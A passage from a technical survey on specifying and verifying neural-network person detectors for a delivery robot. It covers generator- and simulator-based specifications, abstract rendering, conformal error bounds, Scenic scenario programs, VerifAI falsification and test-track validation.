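These studies cover lane markings, runways, vehicles, digits and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but not people. In the nearest case, mentioned by Sydney Katz and colleagues, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev checked a classifier of human faces while a GAN turned the faces. They followed line segments through the latent space, so each check covered one path of gradual change. None of the studies uses a diffusion model, the type used in many of today's most realistic image generators. Diffusion models generate an image by running a large network many times in a row, and a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every run.

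For a proof about generated images to establish the original claim, the generator has to cover the person set:

for all x in P there is a z in Z with G(z) = x

No generator in these studies comes close to producing every image of a person. If a generator G has four inputs, the images it can produce form a four-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. A camera image practically never lies exactly on that surface. The proof, read literally, may therefore not cover any photographs, whereas a proof for a ball around a photograph covers at least that photograph. The engineer has to argue that a detector that is correct on the surface will also be correct near it.

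She also has to argue that no kind of person is far from the surface. Wheelchair users are so rare in datasets such as nuScenes that a generator could match nearly all of the images and never produce a wheelchair. The proof would not reveal this omission, as with any precondition that is too narrow. If the detector was trained on the same photographs, it probably had too few examples of wheelchairs as well, so the generator would leave out cases where the detector is weakest. Serrano and colleagues trained both of their networks on the same images.

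Generated images can also fail to show what z specifies. Suppose G draws an empty lobby for distances beyond eight metres. If the detector answers "no person", the verifier reports a counterexample, and the engineer can see from the image that the generator is at fault. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method, because the image shows which network needs more training. But if the detector answers "person" for the empty lobby, perhaps because it has learned a quirk of the generator, the verifier reports a proof. The engineer then has no image to inspect, and the cell counts as evidence that the robot sees people at that distance.

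Latent numbers are also hard for an inspector to interpret. A proof for "z₃ between −0.8 and 0.8" may or may not cover evening light, and nobody can tell from the numbers. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use only latent numbers with a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and record their values with each training image. In their design, these numbers can change the colours and contrast, but the distance and speed determine the shapes in the image. This suits a stationary obstacle, but people differ in shape, so a generator of people would need extra inputs for height, posture, clothing and carried objects.

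If the engineer divides each input's range into intervals, every extra input multiplies the work. Seven inputs with ten intervals each would make ten million cells. At about a tenth of an hour per cell, the braking benchmark's average, the proof would take a million hours on a graphics processor. This estimate is crude. The braking proofs follow the car through a whole manoeuvre, which takes more computation than checking one image, but the robot's images are larger, and a single number is hardly enough to describe a posture.

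### Measured errors and safety margins

The engineer can at least measure how far generated images are from real photographs that she kept out of the training set. Akinwande and colleagues did this with simulated frames. They report root mean square error, which is 0 for a perfect copy, and structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and drops when shapes are lost.

| Scene | Generator | Error | Similarity |
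| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway | original GAN | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Runway | best of their own | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | their own | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | their own | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The GANs for the braking scenes got the average brightness about right but lost the structure of the scene, which affects how much the results above are worth. Of the benchmark's colour and grey versions, only the grey one has been settled completely, and its images have the lowest similarity in the table.

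An average can be good even when a few images are very bad, so the engineer would do better to fix a limit β and count the held-out photographs that have no generated image within distance β. If 3,000 randomly chosen photographs all pass, she can be 95 per cent confident that at most one in 1,000 further photographs from the same source would fail. A test on photographs from a lobby in summer doesn't support the same claim about a pavement in winter. Even for the same source, the one in 1,000 that fail could include every photograph of a wheelchair user.

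Once she has β, she can enlarge each generated image by that amount and prove the stronger claim

for all z in Z and all x: (|xᵢ − G(z)ᵢ| ≤ β for every i) ⇒ f(x) = person

A proof of this covers every real photograph within β of some generated image. In the two-pixel example, changing both pixels by up to β lowers the score by at most 2β. The lowest score was 0.1, so the proof works for any β below 0.05, or about 12 brightness steps. The image of the dark coat is 0.2 away from the nearest generated image, so the proof still doesn't cover it.

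Adding the margin lets all 8,112 pixel values vary again, in addition to z, which is the problem the generator was meant to remove. Sydney Katz and colleagues planned to combine generated images with pixel noise in future work. The margins would also have to be wide, because current generators have large errors. The best colour generator in the table has an error of 0.118. If its pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the design of its last layer suggests, that is about 15 brightness steps, and some pixels must be off by at least that much. Even for networks trained to be certified, verifiers certified only about a third of CIFAR-10 images when pixel values could change by up to eight steps.

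Under certain conditions, a limit can be derived from theory instead of measured. Wu and colleagues rely on an earlier result about their type of generator. If training has gone well enough, with high probability every real altered photograph has a latent value of at most α whose generated image is within β of it. The constants depend on the generator's loss over all the data it might meet, which the engineer can only estimate from the data she has.

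She would meet the same limit with either method. To find out how well G draws wheelchair users, she needs photographs of wheelchair users with the distance and direction recorded for each. Akinwande and colleagues had such records for their frames only because a simulator had produced the frames.

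## Using a simulator as the definition

A simulator computes each image from a description of the scene, so the right answer is known before the image is generated. Carmakers already use simulators to train and test their networks. In the 2019 CAMUS paper, Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed making the simulator part of the specification as well. The simulator serves the same purpose as a learned generator, but programmers wrote its rules and know what each scene parameter does.

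### Recovering the scene from the image

Write g for the simulator and g(s) for the image it computes from the scene parameters s. In the running example of the CAMUS paper, s lists the features of the road, the weather, and the number and positions of the pedestrians. A realistic simulator may need thousands or even millions of such numbers. For the delivery robot, the claim becomes

for all s in S with a person in s: f(g(s)) = person

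where S is the set of scenes the engineer allows. Nobody has to judge from the pixels whether an image contains a person, because s already contains that fact. The simulator also settles what a person looks like. Typically it has a catalogue of three-dimensional bodies and draws one of them wherever s places a pedestrian. An inspector can look through the catalogue and notice that nobody in it uses a wheelchair. The weights of a trained generator don't allow such a check.

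Girard-Satabin and colleagues ask for more than a yes or no. They split the system into a perception network p, which estimates the scene from the image, and a reasoning part r, which decides what to do. The perception network has to satisfy

for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error allowed in the recovered scene, not a change in pixel values. The engineer can leave out parameters that don't matter, such as decoration, and keep only the position of the nearest person. If the rule is to stop for anyone within 3 metres and ε is half a metre, r has to stop the robot whenever p reports somebody within 3.5 metres. The second proof, which shows that r does this, concerns a few numbers with units, much like the proofs for ACAS Xu. If the rule changes, the engineer only has to redo the second proof.

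A single network trained to go from image to steering command often performs better than a split one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept this drawback and compare the split to the coding rules for safety-critical software, which forbid some useful constructs to make programs easier to check.

They also point out that the tolerance allows different scenes to produce the same image. This works only if the scenes are at most 2ε apart, because p gives one answer for both and that answer must be within ε of each. A child one metre tall at 5 metres has a silhouette of the same height as a two-metre adult at 10 metres. Unless something else in the image indicates the distance, such as where the feet meet the floor, no network can locate both to within half a metre.

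### Black-and-white obstacles

The CAMUS paper tries the idea on a toy problem. The simulator is a short Python script that places white pixels, which represent obstacles, on a square black image. The bottom half of the image is the danger zone. The network has to answer "change direction" if the zone contains at least one white pixel, and "no change" otherwise. Its first hidden layer has half as many units as the image has pixels, and its second has a quarter as many. A tool called ONNX2SMT translates the trained network into logical formulas for general-purpose solvers.

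The 2019 version describes this setup and leaves the results to a later version. *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, the project page at the French computer science laboratory LRI, mentions networks "trained and proved" on images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels, with larger ones in progress. Two of the researchers worked at the research institute CEA List, whose 2020 announcement, *Trusted AI new advances in the formal validation of neural networks*, describes a full-scale test as the next stage.

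A solver is hardly necessary at these sizes. There are 512 black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels and about 5.6 × 10^14 of 7 × 7. A computer checking a billion images a second would finish the larger set in under a week.

The toy problem also avoids the difficulty that the simulator was supposed to solve. Every black-and-white image is allowed, and an obstacle is defined as a white pixel, so the engineer can write the precondition directly on the pixels without mentioning g. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem therefore doesn't need the split between perception and reasoning. ONNX2SMT translates the network but not the simulator, and they left translating simulators to future work.

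### Similar scenes, similar answers

A scene description also allows a better notion of a small change. Seshia and colleagues define semantic robustness as the requirement that similar scenes receive similar answers. With g for the rendering procedure, their formula comes down to

for all s, s′ in S: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(g(s)) ≈ f(g(s′))

The first ≈ compares scenes and the second compares answers. When a person takes a small step, the next frame can fall outside the ball around the previous one, even though the scene description changes by only a few centimetres in one coordinate.

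The detector that always answers "no person" satisfies this formula too, but here a single test can show that it is wrong. Suppose two scenes count as similar if they differ only in the person's position, by at most 10 centimetres. Fifty such steps lead from a person at 5 metres to the same person at 10 metres, and the answer must stay the same at each step. One correct answer at any of these positions therefore proves all the others correct. Balls around photographs rarely overlap, so local robustness usually can't be chained from one photograph to another in this way.

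However, it can spread too far. The steps can continue until the person is a hundred metres away and less than a pixel high, or out of the picture to one side. The formula then requires the answer "person" for an empty view. Seshia and colleagues leave the meaning of "similar" open and say that much work remains on describing scenes and rendering. For the robot, the engineer must at least decide where the set of scenes ends.

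### A proof that leaves out a child

Suppose the robot's camera has a focal length of 40 pixels, which gives it a field of view of about 66 degrees, slightly wider than assumed so far. The simulator draws a person of height h at distance d as an upright silhouette with a height in pixels of

40 · h / d

The detector answers "person" if the silhouette is at least 6 pixels high. The engineer specifies people between 1.5 and 2.0 metres tall, standing 5 to 10 metres away. The silhouette is smallest for the shortest person at the greatest distance:

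40 · 1.5 / 10 = 6

The detector therefore finds everyone in the specified range, which completes the proof. If a child one metre tall stands 8 metres away, the silhouette is 40 · 1.0 / 8 = 5 pixels high, and the detector misses the child. The proof is still valid because the specified range does not include a height of one metre.

Anyone who reads "between 1.5 and 2.0 metres tall" can see that the definition excludes shorter children. If the engineer lowers the minimum height to one metre, the verifier will immediately return a counterexample. She can then lower the detector's threshold to 4 pixels, but a suitcase half a metre high at 5 metres also has a silhouette of 4 pixels. Or she can keep the threshold and restrict the claim to distances of up to 6.6 metres.

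### A person behind a van

The parameters can also place a person where the camera can't see them. Suppose s contains a woman 8 metres from the robot and a van parked between them. The image g(s) shows only the van, and the detector outputs "no person". This is a counterexample to the claim, but no detector could detect her from this image, because the simulator produces the same image without her. The CAMUS formula has the same problem if it covers all scenes, since p would have to output the position of somebody behind a van.

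The claim therefore needs a visibility rule V:

for all s in S with a person in s and V(s): f(g(s)) = person

V could be the earlier visibility test, which requires that removing the woman from the scene change at least k pixels. But if the van hides her and only her shadow shows, removing her also removes the shadow, so she counts as visible. If she wears a grey coat in front of an equally grey wall, removing her changes few pixels, so she counts as hidden.

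The simulator can instead record which object each pixel shows, and V can count the pixels that show her body. This deals with both the shadow and the coat. But somebody has to decide whether her hat, her umbrella or a wheelchair counts as part of her body. The rule also requires the detector to find her even when her coat is indistinguishable from the wall.

With a fixed pixel threshold k, more of a person has to be in view the farther away she is. An unobstructed woman 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 21 pixels at 8 metres and 85 pixels at 4 metres. If k = 10, half of her has to be in view at 8 metres, but little more than her head and a shoulder at 4 metres. The engineer could require a fixed share of the body instead, but then somebody far away can count as visible with only three or four pixels in view. The annotators' instructions for street photographs had to address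 the same problems by setting limits on size and occlusion. The visibility rule is therefore still a definition of "an image containing a person", reduced to a threshold and a decision about what belongs to a body. A computer can apply it identically to every scene, whereas annotators sometimes overlook people.

### A camera made of ReLU units

To prove anything about f(g(s)), a verifier needs g in a form it can process. A commercial simulator is a large body of ordinary code, which neural network verifiers don't accept. Researchers have therefore rebuilt the essential part, the camera, as a network whose weights they calculate by hand.

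Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did this for an aircraft that lands by camera. The image has 16 × 16 pixels, each black or white, and shows only the two long edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The main obstacle is that a camera divides by distance, and a ReLU network can't represent division exactly. In the silhouette example, the engineer can check 40 · h ≥ 6 · d instead of dividing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry similarly describe the aircraft by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, rather than by its position and pitch, so the division has already taken place when the network begins.

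A pixel should be white if the line between these two points crosses one of the pixel's four sides. The test for a crossing compares the signs of simple expressions in the new coordinates. Absolute values are enough for that comparison, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To draw one straight runway edge, the camera needs 68 units per pixel, or 17,408 units for the whole image. The network that steers the aircraft has 256 units. For an image of 52 × 52 pixels, the camera would need 183,872 units per edge.

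They then joined the camera to the steering network and divided the possible views into 4,096 small cubes. From the aircraft's equations of motion, they calculated how much the steering command could vary within a cube before the aircraft might enter a forbidden region. The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average to check that the network stayed within this limit. Checking all the cubes at that rate would take about 86 hours.

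The ReLU camera can't produce exactly the same images as an ideal pinhole camera, although the paper states that it does. As the aircraft moves, a pixel in the pinhole model jumps from 0 to 1, whereas the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. The printed rule for whether a point is visible also contains a slip. It requires the point to be within the image's width *or* its height, so a point far off to the side would count as visible. The ReLU camera doesn't use this rule, but an inspector has to check such lines because any mistake in the camera model becomes part of the specification.

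Santa Cruz and Shoukry list image noise and the number of pixels as limitations of their method, and they plan to add more complex shapes. The method suits runways because two lines are enough to draw one. A recognisable person takes more detail, so a detector of people needs a richer scene.

### Bounding every view of a scanned scene

Gaussian splatting is a recent technique for reconstructing a real place from photographs. It represents the scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, called Gaussians, each with a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity. To compute a pixel, the renderer projects every blob onto the image, works out its opacity aᵢ at that pixel, and blends the colours cᵢ from front to back:

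colour = Σᵢ Tᵢ · aᵢ · cᵢ

Tᵢ, the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of blob i, is the product of (1 − aⱼ) over those blobs.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute bounds on this formula for a range of camera positions at once. They prove that each pixel stays between a darkest and a brightest value in every image from that range. Most steps work with the linear bounds that verifiers already use for networks, but the sorting from front to back does not, because two blobs may swap places as the camera moves. A method that bounds "the first blob" and "the second blob" separately can count the same red blob as both. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, so each contributes once. In an example with three blobs, this lowers the upper bound for red from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

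The table shows some of their runs. The camera ranges are in each scene's own units. For the toy bulldozer, 0.1 corresponds to 10 centimetres. The gap is the distance between the darkest and brightest colours of a pixel, averaged over the image. It would be 0 if the colour were known exactly and 1.73 if any colour were possible.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera range | Image | Time | Gap, proved | Gap, sampled |
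| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 in all directions | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | turning by ±17° | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine tree | 113,368 | ±10 along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 in all directions | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
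| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 in all directions | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Ten centimetres is ten thousand times the displacement in the MetaRoom problems of the verification competition. But these runs only bound the images and don't certify a network on them, and the bounds are loose. A ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph corresponds to a gap of 0.11, and certification at that radius already fails for most test images. Only the tree stump has a gap close to 0.11, and its camera hardly moves. In the garden, the proved gap is about fourteen times the sampled one. Li and colleagues get tighter bounds by cutting the camera range into more pieces, but this increases the run time. They used 20 pieces for the first row and 200 for the pine tree.

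An older method for scenes made of triangles took up to 29 minutes on problems that the newer method finished in under two. The older method's average gap was as small or smaller in every comparison, but it can't handle a camera that turns.

*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, passes the bounded images to a verifier, together with an image classifier, an object detector or a network that estimates positions. In one example, a camera circles an aeroplane, and the method finds the viewing angles from which the classifier is certain to recognise it. The method handles scenes with up to a million blobs and scenes stored as a neural network. Ji and colleagues report that their bounds exceed sampled ranges by up to 3 per cent, which would be a large improvement on the table.

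The robot's manufacturer could scan a lobby with a person standing in it and certify the detector for a range of robot positions. A 10-by-10-metre floor contains 2,500 squares with 20-centimetre sides. At 45 minutes per square, as for the bulldozer, the rendering alone would take about 1,900 hours for one viewing direction and one position of the person. The method also accepts ranges for the blobs, so the person could move. But when the person changes posture, thousands of blobs move together, and the engineer would have to describe that movement with a few parameters to keep the bounds from becoming useless.

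### Errors against real photographs

All these proofs concern g(s), while the robot's detector receives c(s), the camera's image. Even a small difference between the two can matter. If the real focal length in the silhouette example is 39 pixels instead of 40, a person 1.5 metres tall at 10 metres has a silhouette of 5.85 pixels, and the detector misses somebody whom the proof covers. The engineer can fix this by making the focal length a scene parameter that ranges from 39 to 41 pixels. This works for any error she has thought of and can describe with a number, but not for raindrops on the lens if the simulator doesn't model them.

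Girard-Satabin and colleagues require the simulator's images to look sufficiently real and to cover sufficiently diverse situations, but they don't give a test for either condition. They also describe how to prove one perception network correct for several simulators by comparing only the parameters that all the simulators share, such as the number and positions of the pedestrians. A network that relies on a quirk of one simulator may then fail on another, but the method would still miss mistakes common to all of them.

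Scanned scenes have an advantage here because the engineer can take more photographs of the same place and compare them with the renderer's output. Two papers from 2026 use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from held-out examples, to turn such comparisons into guarantees. The method assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantileGS*, predict a limit on the rendering error for each pixel, then correct the limits using held-out photographs. They point out that abstract rendering certifies how the rendered image varies, not how far it is from a photograph. They aimed to keep 90 per cent of new pixels within their limits. The correction raised the share from 69.6 to 89.6 per cent on one collection of scenes and from 80.1 to 92.1 per cent on another. In the second collection the average limit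 was 0.093, or about 24 brightness steps, three times the radius of 8/255.

This guarantee is an average over pixels, and the errors can be concentrated in a few images. Chu, Pan and Shi (2026), in *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, measured how often that happens. In 13 real scenes, limits set by pooling all pixels held for 89.9 per cent of pixels, but only 61.4 per cent of the images had at least 90 per cent of their pixels within the limits. They therefore make a promise about whole images:

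probability that at least 90 per cent of a new image's pixels are within their limits ≥ 90 per cent

For each held-out photograph, the method finds the smallest factor by which the predicted limits must be multiplied to include 90 per cent of its pixels. It then sorts the factors from all m photographs and uses the one at position 0.9 · (m + 1), rounded up. The method needs at least nine photographs, and with exactly nine it uses the largest factor. In the experiments, between 91.7 and 92.0 per cent of the images met the condition.

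The remaining 10 per cent of pixels are a serious problem for the robot. Its image has 2,704 pixels, so 270 of them may have errors of any size. An adult 5 metres away covers about 54 pixels, so the guarantee can hold even if the renderer gets the entire person wrong.

To use this rule in a proof, the engineer would have to show that the detector answers "person" for every image in which at least 90 per cent of the pixels are within their limits of g(s). Those images include one where the 54 pixels that showed the person now show the wall behind. A good detector answers "no person" for that image, so the claim is false for any such detector.

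To exclude such images, she has to allow fewer free pixels than the smallest person covers. The child at 8 metres covers about eight pixels, so 99.7 per cent of the pixels must stay within their limits. The limits then have to be wide enough for nearly all of the worst pixels, such as those along edges. She also has to raise the share of images for which the guarantee holds. For 99.9 per cent, she needs at least 999 held-out photographs of the same scene. Even then, a camera taking ten images a second could record an image outside the guarantee about every 100 seconds.

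## Describing scenes in a grammar and searching for missed people

A claim about simulated images covers a set of allowed scenes. The simplest way to define that set is to give each scene parameter a range, but separate ranges describe a street badly. If the positions of a van and a pedestrian vary independently, the simulator will sometimes put the pedestrian inside the van, and will only rarely place the van so that it hides half of the pedestrian's body. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing such arrangements. Each program describes a family of scenes and how likely each scene is. A sampler draws scenes from the program, a simulator turns them into images, and the engineer checks the detector's answer for each image. This can uncover failures but can't prove there are none.

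### A person behind a van

Suppose a van has parked with two wheels on the pavement at dusk. The robot is about to drive around it, and somebody is standing in front of the van, where the robot can see only part of them. In Scenic, the engineer could write:

```
param time = Range(20, 21)
ego = Robot on pavement
van = Van left of (ego offset by 0 @ Range(3, 5))
corner = front right of van
ped = Pedestrian at (corner offset by Range(-0.2, 0.2) @ Range(0.5, 3))
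require (distance to ped) < 8
```

The first line picks a time between 8 and 9 p.m., and `Range` makes all values in an interval equally likely. `ego` is the object that carries the camera, here a robot at a random point on the pavement. In `X @ Y`, X is metres to the right and Y is metres ahead. The third line places the middle of the van's right side 3 to 5 metres straight ahead of the robot, so the camera looks along that side. The pedestrian stands between half a metre and 3 metres beyond the van's front corner, and at most 20 centimetres to the left or right of it. The last line is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet.

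To draw a scene, the sampler picks a random value wherever the program leaves a choice. Suppose it picks 4.8 metres as the distance to the middle of the van's side and puts the pedestrian 1.9 metres beyond the corner. If the van is 5 metres long, the pedestrian is 4.8 + 2.5 + 1.9 = 9.2 metres away. This violates the requirement, so the sampler discards the scene and starts again. This time it picks 8.41 p.m., 3.4 metres for the van, and a position 1.1 metres beyond the corner and 5 centimetres to the left. The pedestrian is now 7 metres away, and the sampler keeps the scene. By default it also checks that objects don't overlap, that they lie within the permitted area and that they are visible from the robot.

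The sampler keeps about 40 per cent of the scenes it generates from this program. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Discarding scenes also changes how often the remaining ones occur. The program draws the van's distance evenly from 3 to 5 metres, but the distance is under 4 metres in 75 per cent of the kept scenes, because a pedestrian beyond a more distant van is often over the 8-metre limit. To make a condition hold in most scenes but not all, an engineer can write `require[0.9]`, and the sampler then enforces the condition for a random 90 per cent of scenes and ignores it for the rest.

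The simulator draws the scene next. With a focal length of 40 pixels, as in the silhouette example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide is about 10 pixels high and 3 pixels wide at 7 metres. The van hides everything to the left of straight ahead, including 60 per cent of this pedestrian, which leaves about 11 of the pedestrian's pixels in view. The engineer then checks whether the detector outputs "person".

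In other scenes from the same program, only about two pixels of the pedestrian are in view, and "no person" may be a reasonable answer. In the 2018 version, Scenic's visibility test checks only distance and viewing angle, so it counts somebody completely behind the van as visible. The engineer therefore still needs a visibility rule based on pixel counts.

### What the word "Pedestrian" stands for

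The program specifies exactly where the pedestrian may stand and how often, but not what a pedestrian looks like. `Pedestrian` names a library entry that someone has to supply for each simulator, and the body comes from the simulator. According to *GzScenic* (2021), which connects Scenic to the robot simulator Gazebo, Scenic treats each object, and so each person, as a bounding box when it arranges a scene.

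Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as their simulator. Their library had 13 car models with fixed shapes, and a program could choose only the model and its colour. If the robot's library contains twelve standing adults, every proof or test based on the program above covers only those twelve, so an inspector has to check the library as well as the program.

Later versions of the language also describe movement. *Scenic* (2020) adds behaviours that unfold over time and that other events can interrupt. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls into the lane of the car under test. The engineer could have the pedestrian step out from behind the van when the robot comes within 5 metres. She would then need a library with a walking motion for each body.

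Writing such programs takes practice, but some of the work can be automated. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes functional, abstract, logical and concrete scenarios. A functional scenario is a sentence such as "somebody steps out from behind a parked van", while a concrete one fixes every number. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a generator that automates part of the conversion from functional to concrete. The user specifies the map, each vehicle's manoeuvre and the vehicles' relative positions, and the generator writes the Scenic program.

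A language model could write the program from the sentence or from an accident report. Someone would then have to check that the program means the same thing as the sentence. If the model wrote `Range(0.3, 0.6)` for the pedestrian's sideways position, the program would run without errors, but the van would never hide the pedestrian.

### Testing and retraining a car detector

Fremont and colleagues tried Scenic on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars. They measured recall, the share of cars that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its boxes that match a car. They trained it on 4,000 images of ordinary scenes with one to four cars, and then wrote programs for good and bad conditions. Precision was 85.7 per cent at noon in sunshine and 72.8 per cent at midnight in rain. Recall hardly differed, at 94.3 and 92.8 per cent. In darkness and rain, the detector therefore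 drew more boxes that matched no car but missed only a few more cars.

They also used Scenic to improve the training data. In one experiment, they replaced 250 of 5,000 images from an existing collection with images in which one car partly hides another. In another, they began with a single image in which the network had mistaken one car for three. They wrote nine programs that kept some features of this scene and varied others, and drew 150 images from each. Precision was 50.5 per cent when only the background varied and 80.3 per cent when the car's model and colour varied, so the failure had more to do with the car than with its surroundings. Further variations showed that the distance to the camera mattered too, so they replaced a tenth of the training images with images of cars close to the camera. For comparison, they also replaced that tenth with cropped, flipped and blurred copies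 of the image the network had got wrong.

| Replacement images | Tested on | Precision before and after, % | Recall before and after, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% partly hidden cars | partly hidden cars | 62.8, 68.9 | 65.7, 67.3 |
| 5% partly hidden cars | the existing collection | 72.9, 73.1 | 37.1, 37.0 |
| 10% close cars | ordinary scenes | 82.9, 87.4 | 92.7, 91.6 |
| 10% copies of one failure | ordinary scenes | 82.9, 78.7 | 92.7, 92.1 |

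Fremont and colleagues present the first and third rows as improvements, and both did improve precision. For a robot that must not miss anyone, recall matters more, and none of the replacements clearly raised it. The gain of 1.6 points on partly hidden cars is smaller than the variation between training runs. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about people, who vary in shape far more than 13 models of car do.

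### Directed search

Falsification directs the search towards likely failures, whereas random sampling mostly produces scenes that a good detector handles easily. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for falsification that accepts Scenic programs as descriptions of the environment. Its sampler proposes a scene and the simulator runs it. A monitor then computes a score, which is positive if the system met its requirement and closer to zero if it only just did. The sampler uses the scores to choose further scenes, and the toolkit stores each failure in a table with the scene parameters that produced it.

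A plain "person" or "no person" would give the sampler little information. For the robot, the monitor could use the detector's score for "person" minus its score for "no person". If this difference is 0.8 at 8.10 p.m. and 0.2 at 8.50 p.m., the sampler will try more scenes late in the hour. Two of VerifAI's methods, Bayesian optimisation and cross-entropy sampling, use earlier scores to choose new scenes. Others don't use them, such as random sampling and Halton sequences, which spread the scenes evenly over the allowed ranges.

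Dreossi and colleagues set their requirement for the whole vehicle instead of the detector. In their example, a car has to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones while keeping a minimum distance from the cones. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer might never think to test that colour, but a table of failures makes the pattern easy to notice.

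In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to find conditions in which an aircraft strayed far from the runway's centre line or left the runway. They then sorted these failures by cause and retrained the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure but not all. Seshia and colleagues mention the term "semi-formal verification" for such methods, because the requirement is formal but the search may miss failures.

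### Searching only where a miss matters

Briefly failing to detect a distant person does no harm, so the engineer can save work by searching only for misses that could lead to a collision.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for a simulated emergency brake. The car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar handles distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that an image classifier has to warn the brake system. The requirement is that the car never hits the vehicle.

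Before looking at any images, they ran the simulation with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. At some combinations of speed and distance, the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, so classification errors aren't the cause. At others, it stops in time even with the always-wrong one. The real classifier can affect whether the car crashes only at the remaining combinations, where the perfect classifier prevents a crash and the always-wrong one doesn't.

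They then generated road images for these combinations, varying the vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. At 25 miles per hour, such a miss led to a crash when the vehicle was 40 metres away, but at 45 metres the car still stopped in time. A newer classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the radar covers that distance.

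In a second experiment, the obstacle was a cow. The network classified about 95 per cent of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision when Dreossi and colleagues used them in the simulator.

The two imaginary classifiers may not cover everything a real one can do. A vehicle that stops detecting an obstacle, speeds up, detects it again and brakes could be in more danger than one that never detected it and kept a steady speed. The method would not reveal this danger if both imaginary classifiers led to a safe stop. The engineer would have to check that her robot doesn't speed up between detections, or add a third imaginary classifier that is wrong in every other image.

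### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the engineer draws 3,000 scenes at random from her program, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. As with the 3,000 held-out photographs, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most one scene in 1,000. But this rate applies only to scenes drawn from her program, with her library and simulator.

If the library picks a child in 1 per cent of scenes, a detector with a failure rate of one in 1,000 could still miss one child in ten. Near a school, where half the pedestrians may be children, the same detector would miss one pedestrian in twenty. The test included few children because the program gave them a low probability, even though it made no mistake about where people stand or what they look like. The engineer can draw a separate set of scenes for children, but only if she thinks to do so.

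A run that finds no failures does not prove the detector correct, even under the program's own probabilities. Suppose the detector fails only when the pedestrian's sideways position is within one strip 4 millimetres wide and the time is within one 36-second period, when the light is wrong. Each is 1 per cent of its range, so the combination occurs in one scene in 10,000. A run of 3,000 random scenes has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Testing more scenes would lower that chance, but the program allows infinitely many, and a proof would have to bound the detector's answer over all of them, as in the work on abstract rendering.

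A directed search is more likely to find the strip if the detector's scores fall gradually towards it. If they drop suddenly, the search can't use them to get closer. When a directed search finds nothing, the engineer can't estimate a failure rate from the number of scenes tested, because the sampler no longer draws scenes with the probabilities set in the program. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of search and report their results separately.

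### Repeating simulated scenes on a test track

A car may fail in simulation only because the simulator is flawed, or pass and still fail on the street. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both problems with a real car. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their Scenic program, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers vary: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centre of the car must stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

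About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests violated this requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests and repeated them on the track, with a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

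Of the 8 track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, 5 were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. Simulation therefore worked well for selecting which tests to run on a track. This selection mattered because setting up took eight people half a day, and a random choice from the 1,294 tests would mostly have produced uneventful runs.

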